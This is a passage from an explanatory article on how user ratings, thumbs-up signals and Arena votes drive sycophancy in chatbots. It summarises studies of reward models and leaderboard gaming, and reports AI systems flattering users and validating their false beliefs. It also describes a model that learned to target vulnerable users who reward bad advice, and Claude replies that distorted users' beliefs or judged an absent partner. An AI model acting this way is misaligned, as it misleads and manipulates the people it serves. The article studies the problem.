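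The heart-based reward model also gave refusals lower scores, even when refusing was appropriate. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter this, but safety scores still fell somewhat. The largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user may be especially open to influence. Han and colleagues did not test whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, so their results neither confirm nor refute the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

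### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

A model may be sycophantic before anyone rates its answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much preference training adds. When training is weak, the change in how often a model endorses a user's false belief is approximately

β × p × (1 - p) × g

β is the strength of training, p is how often the model already endorses the belief, and g is the average reward for endorsing it minus the average reward for correcting it. If the model endorses the belief half the time, p × (1 - p) is 0.25. If it does so 1% of the time, the product is about 0.01, so the same biased reward has one twenty-fifth of the effect. Biased ratings therefore do the most damage when earlier training has left the model about equally likely to endorse the belief or correct it.

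Much of a model's sycophancy often comes from training before the preference stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

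When sycophancy appears in training depends on its kind. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models. Even before post-training, the models leaned toward a wrong answer suggested in the question, and leaned further if a professor had suggested it. But they mostly kept their own answer when a user objected without giving a reason. After post-training, every model gave in to such objections more often. Post-training includes fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that people's preferences caused the change.

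These studies weaken the idea that human approval is the main source of all sycophancy. They don't rule out thumbs ratings as a cause, because the models they examined were not products trained on their own users' ratings.

### Votes in exchange for free use

Visitors to Arena, a website also known as LMArena or Chatbot Arena, enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They are not paid for their votes, but they can use leading models for free. Arena ranks the models from these votes with the Bradley-Terry formula.

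Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined whether voters favour answers that agree with them. They took the share of comparisons in which voters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Judges | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims | High-stakes claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Paid annotators | +10.6 | +3.4 | +2.9 |
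| Arena | Unpaid voters | +8.6 | +23.4 | +16.3 |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | +1.5 | -2.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, Anthropic's paid annotators favoured agreement slightly more than Arena's voters did, so paying people doesn't remove the bias. But when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Arena's voters favoured agreement far more than the annotators did. The lack of payment may not be the reason, because the datasets also differed in their prompts, instructions and candidate answers.

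Developers also use Arena to choose between versions of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with models on the site. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only their best result. They also estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. LMArena says it shows new and top-rated models more often because visitors want to try them.

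Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model to test how much Arena data improves performance. When they raised the share of Arena data in its training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard increased from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result is not evidence about human votes.

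The two sides also disagree about how much private testing inflates a score. The study's summary reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but its main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. In a real test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so these results don't settle the size of the effect.

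Real differences between the versions affect a model's values more than luck does. Arena considers it a benefit that developers can find the version people like best. But choosing the most popular of 27 versions favours whatever voters reward, even if nobody trains on the votes. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for a system that writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If flattering answers are common among the top scorers, choosing from more answers produces more flattery.

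The version of Llama 4 that Meta made for Arena's voters differed considerably from the public one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Surge AI reports that this version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis, but didn't give the time. Surge AI also disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it checked, and argues that voters reward impressive formatting over accuracy. Surge AI sells human data, so it has an interest in making free votes look bad.

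Arena's current rules address some of the criticism. Under the policy Arena updated in April 2026, developers may still test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. If a developer then releases one of them, that version's score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. It still shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models, so they get both a ranking and material for further training.

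### What users know, and what they can't yet judge

Users' ratings come from far more people than paid annotators' ratings do, and users know what they wanted and whether they got it. An annotator has to imagine being bereaved, but a user who has just told a chatbot about a church funeral can say whether a prayer in its reply was welcome.

Such ratings can also solve part of the hidden-context problem. Han and colleagues' reward model read up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, so if the user had mentioned a faith, it could learn that religious condolences suit religious mourners without averaging their preferences with everyone else's. But the model that Williams and colleagues trained used the same kind of context to identify users who would reward bad advice.

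Users' ratings most clearly favour warmth, agreement and compliance. These are often good qualities in a reply to someone in mourning. They become a problem when a good answer is unwelcome, or when its consequences appear only later.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025 for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the potential for distortion was moderate or severe. Severe cases were rare, with serious potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. The most common cause was Claude validating what the user already believed.

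Some users immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. A rating given before they sent it would not reflect that regret, so a developer would have to ask again later. But most of the users who had acted on a false belief still held it. Asking them again would probably produce another thumbs-up, and only someone outside the conversation could correct the rating. An outside rater is also needed when Claude tells a user that an absent partner is a narcissist, because the partner never gets to rate the answer.

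Outside checks can be inexpensive. Having annotators review 10,000 answers that users gave a thumbs-up would cost about $6,700 at the 2023 list price, although users might object to strangers reading their conversations. For some questions, an automatic check is enough. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that since October 2026, one of the site's scores has used an AI judge to check whether agents' computer commands failed. A visitor reading the final answer might never notice such a failure.

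Measuring long-term satisfaction is harder. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week later, but they caution that long-term signals are much harder to predict from individual answers. A returning user isn't necessarily better off. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. A developer who rewarded return visits would count these users as a success.
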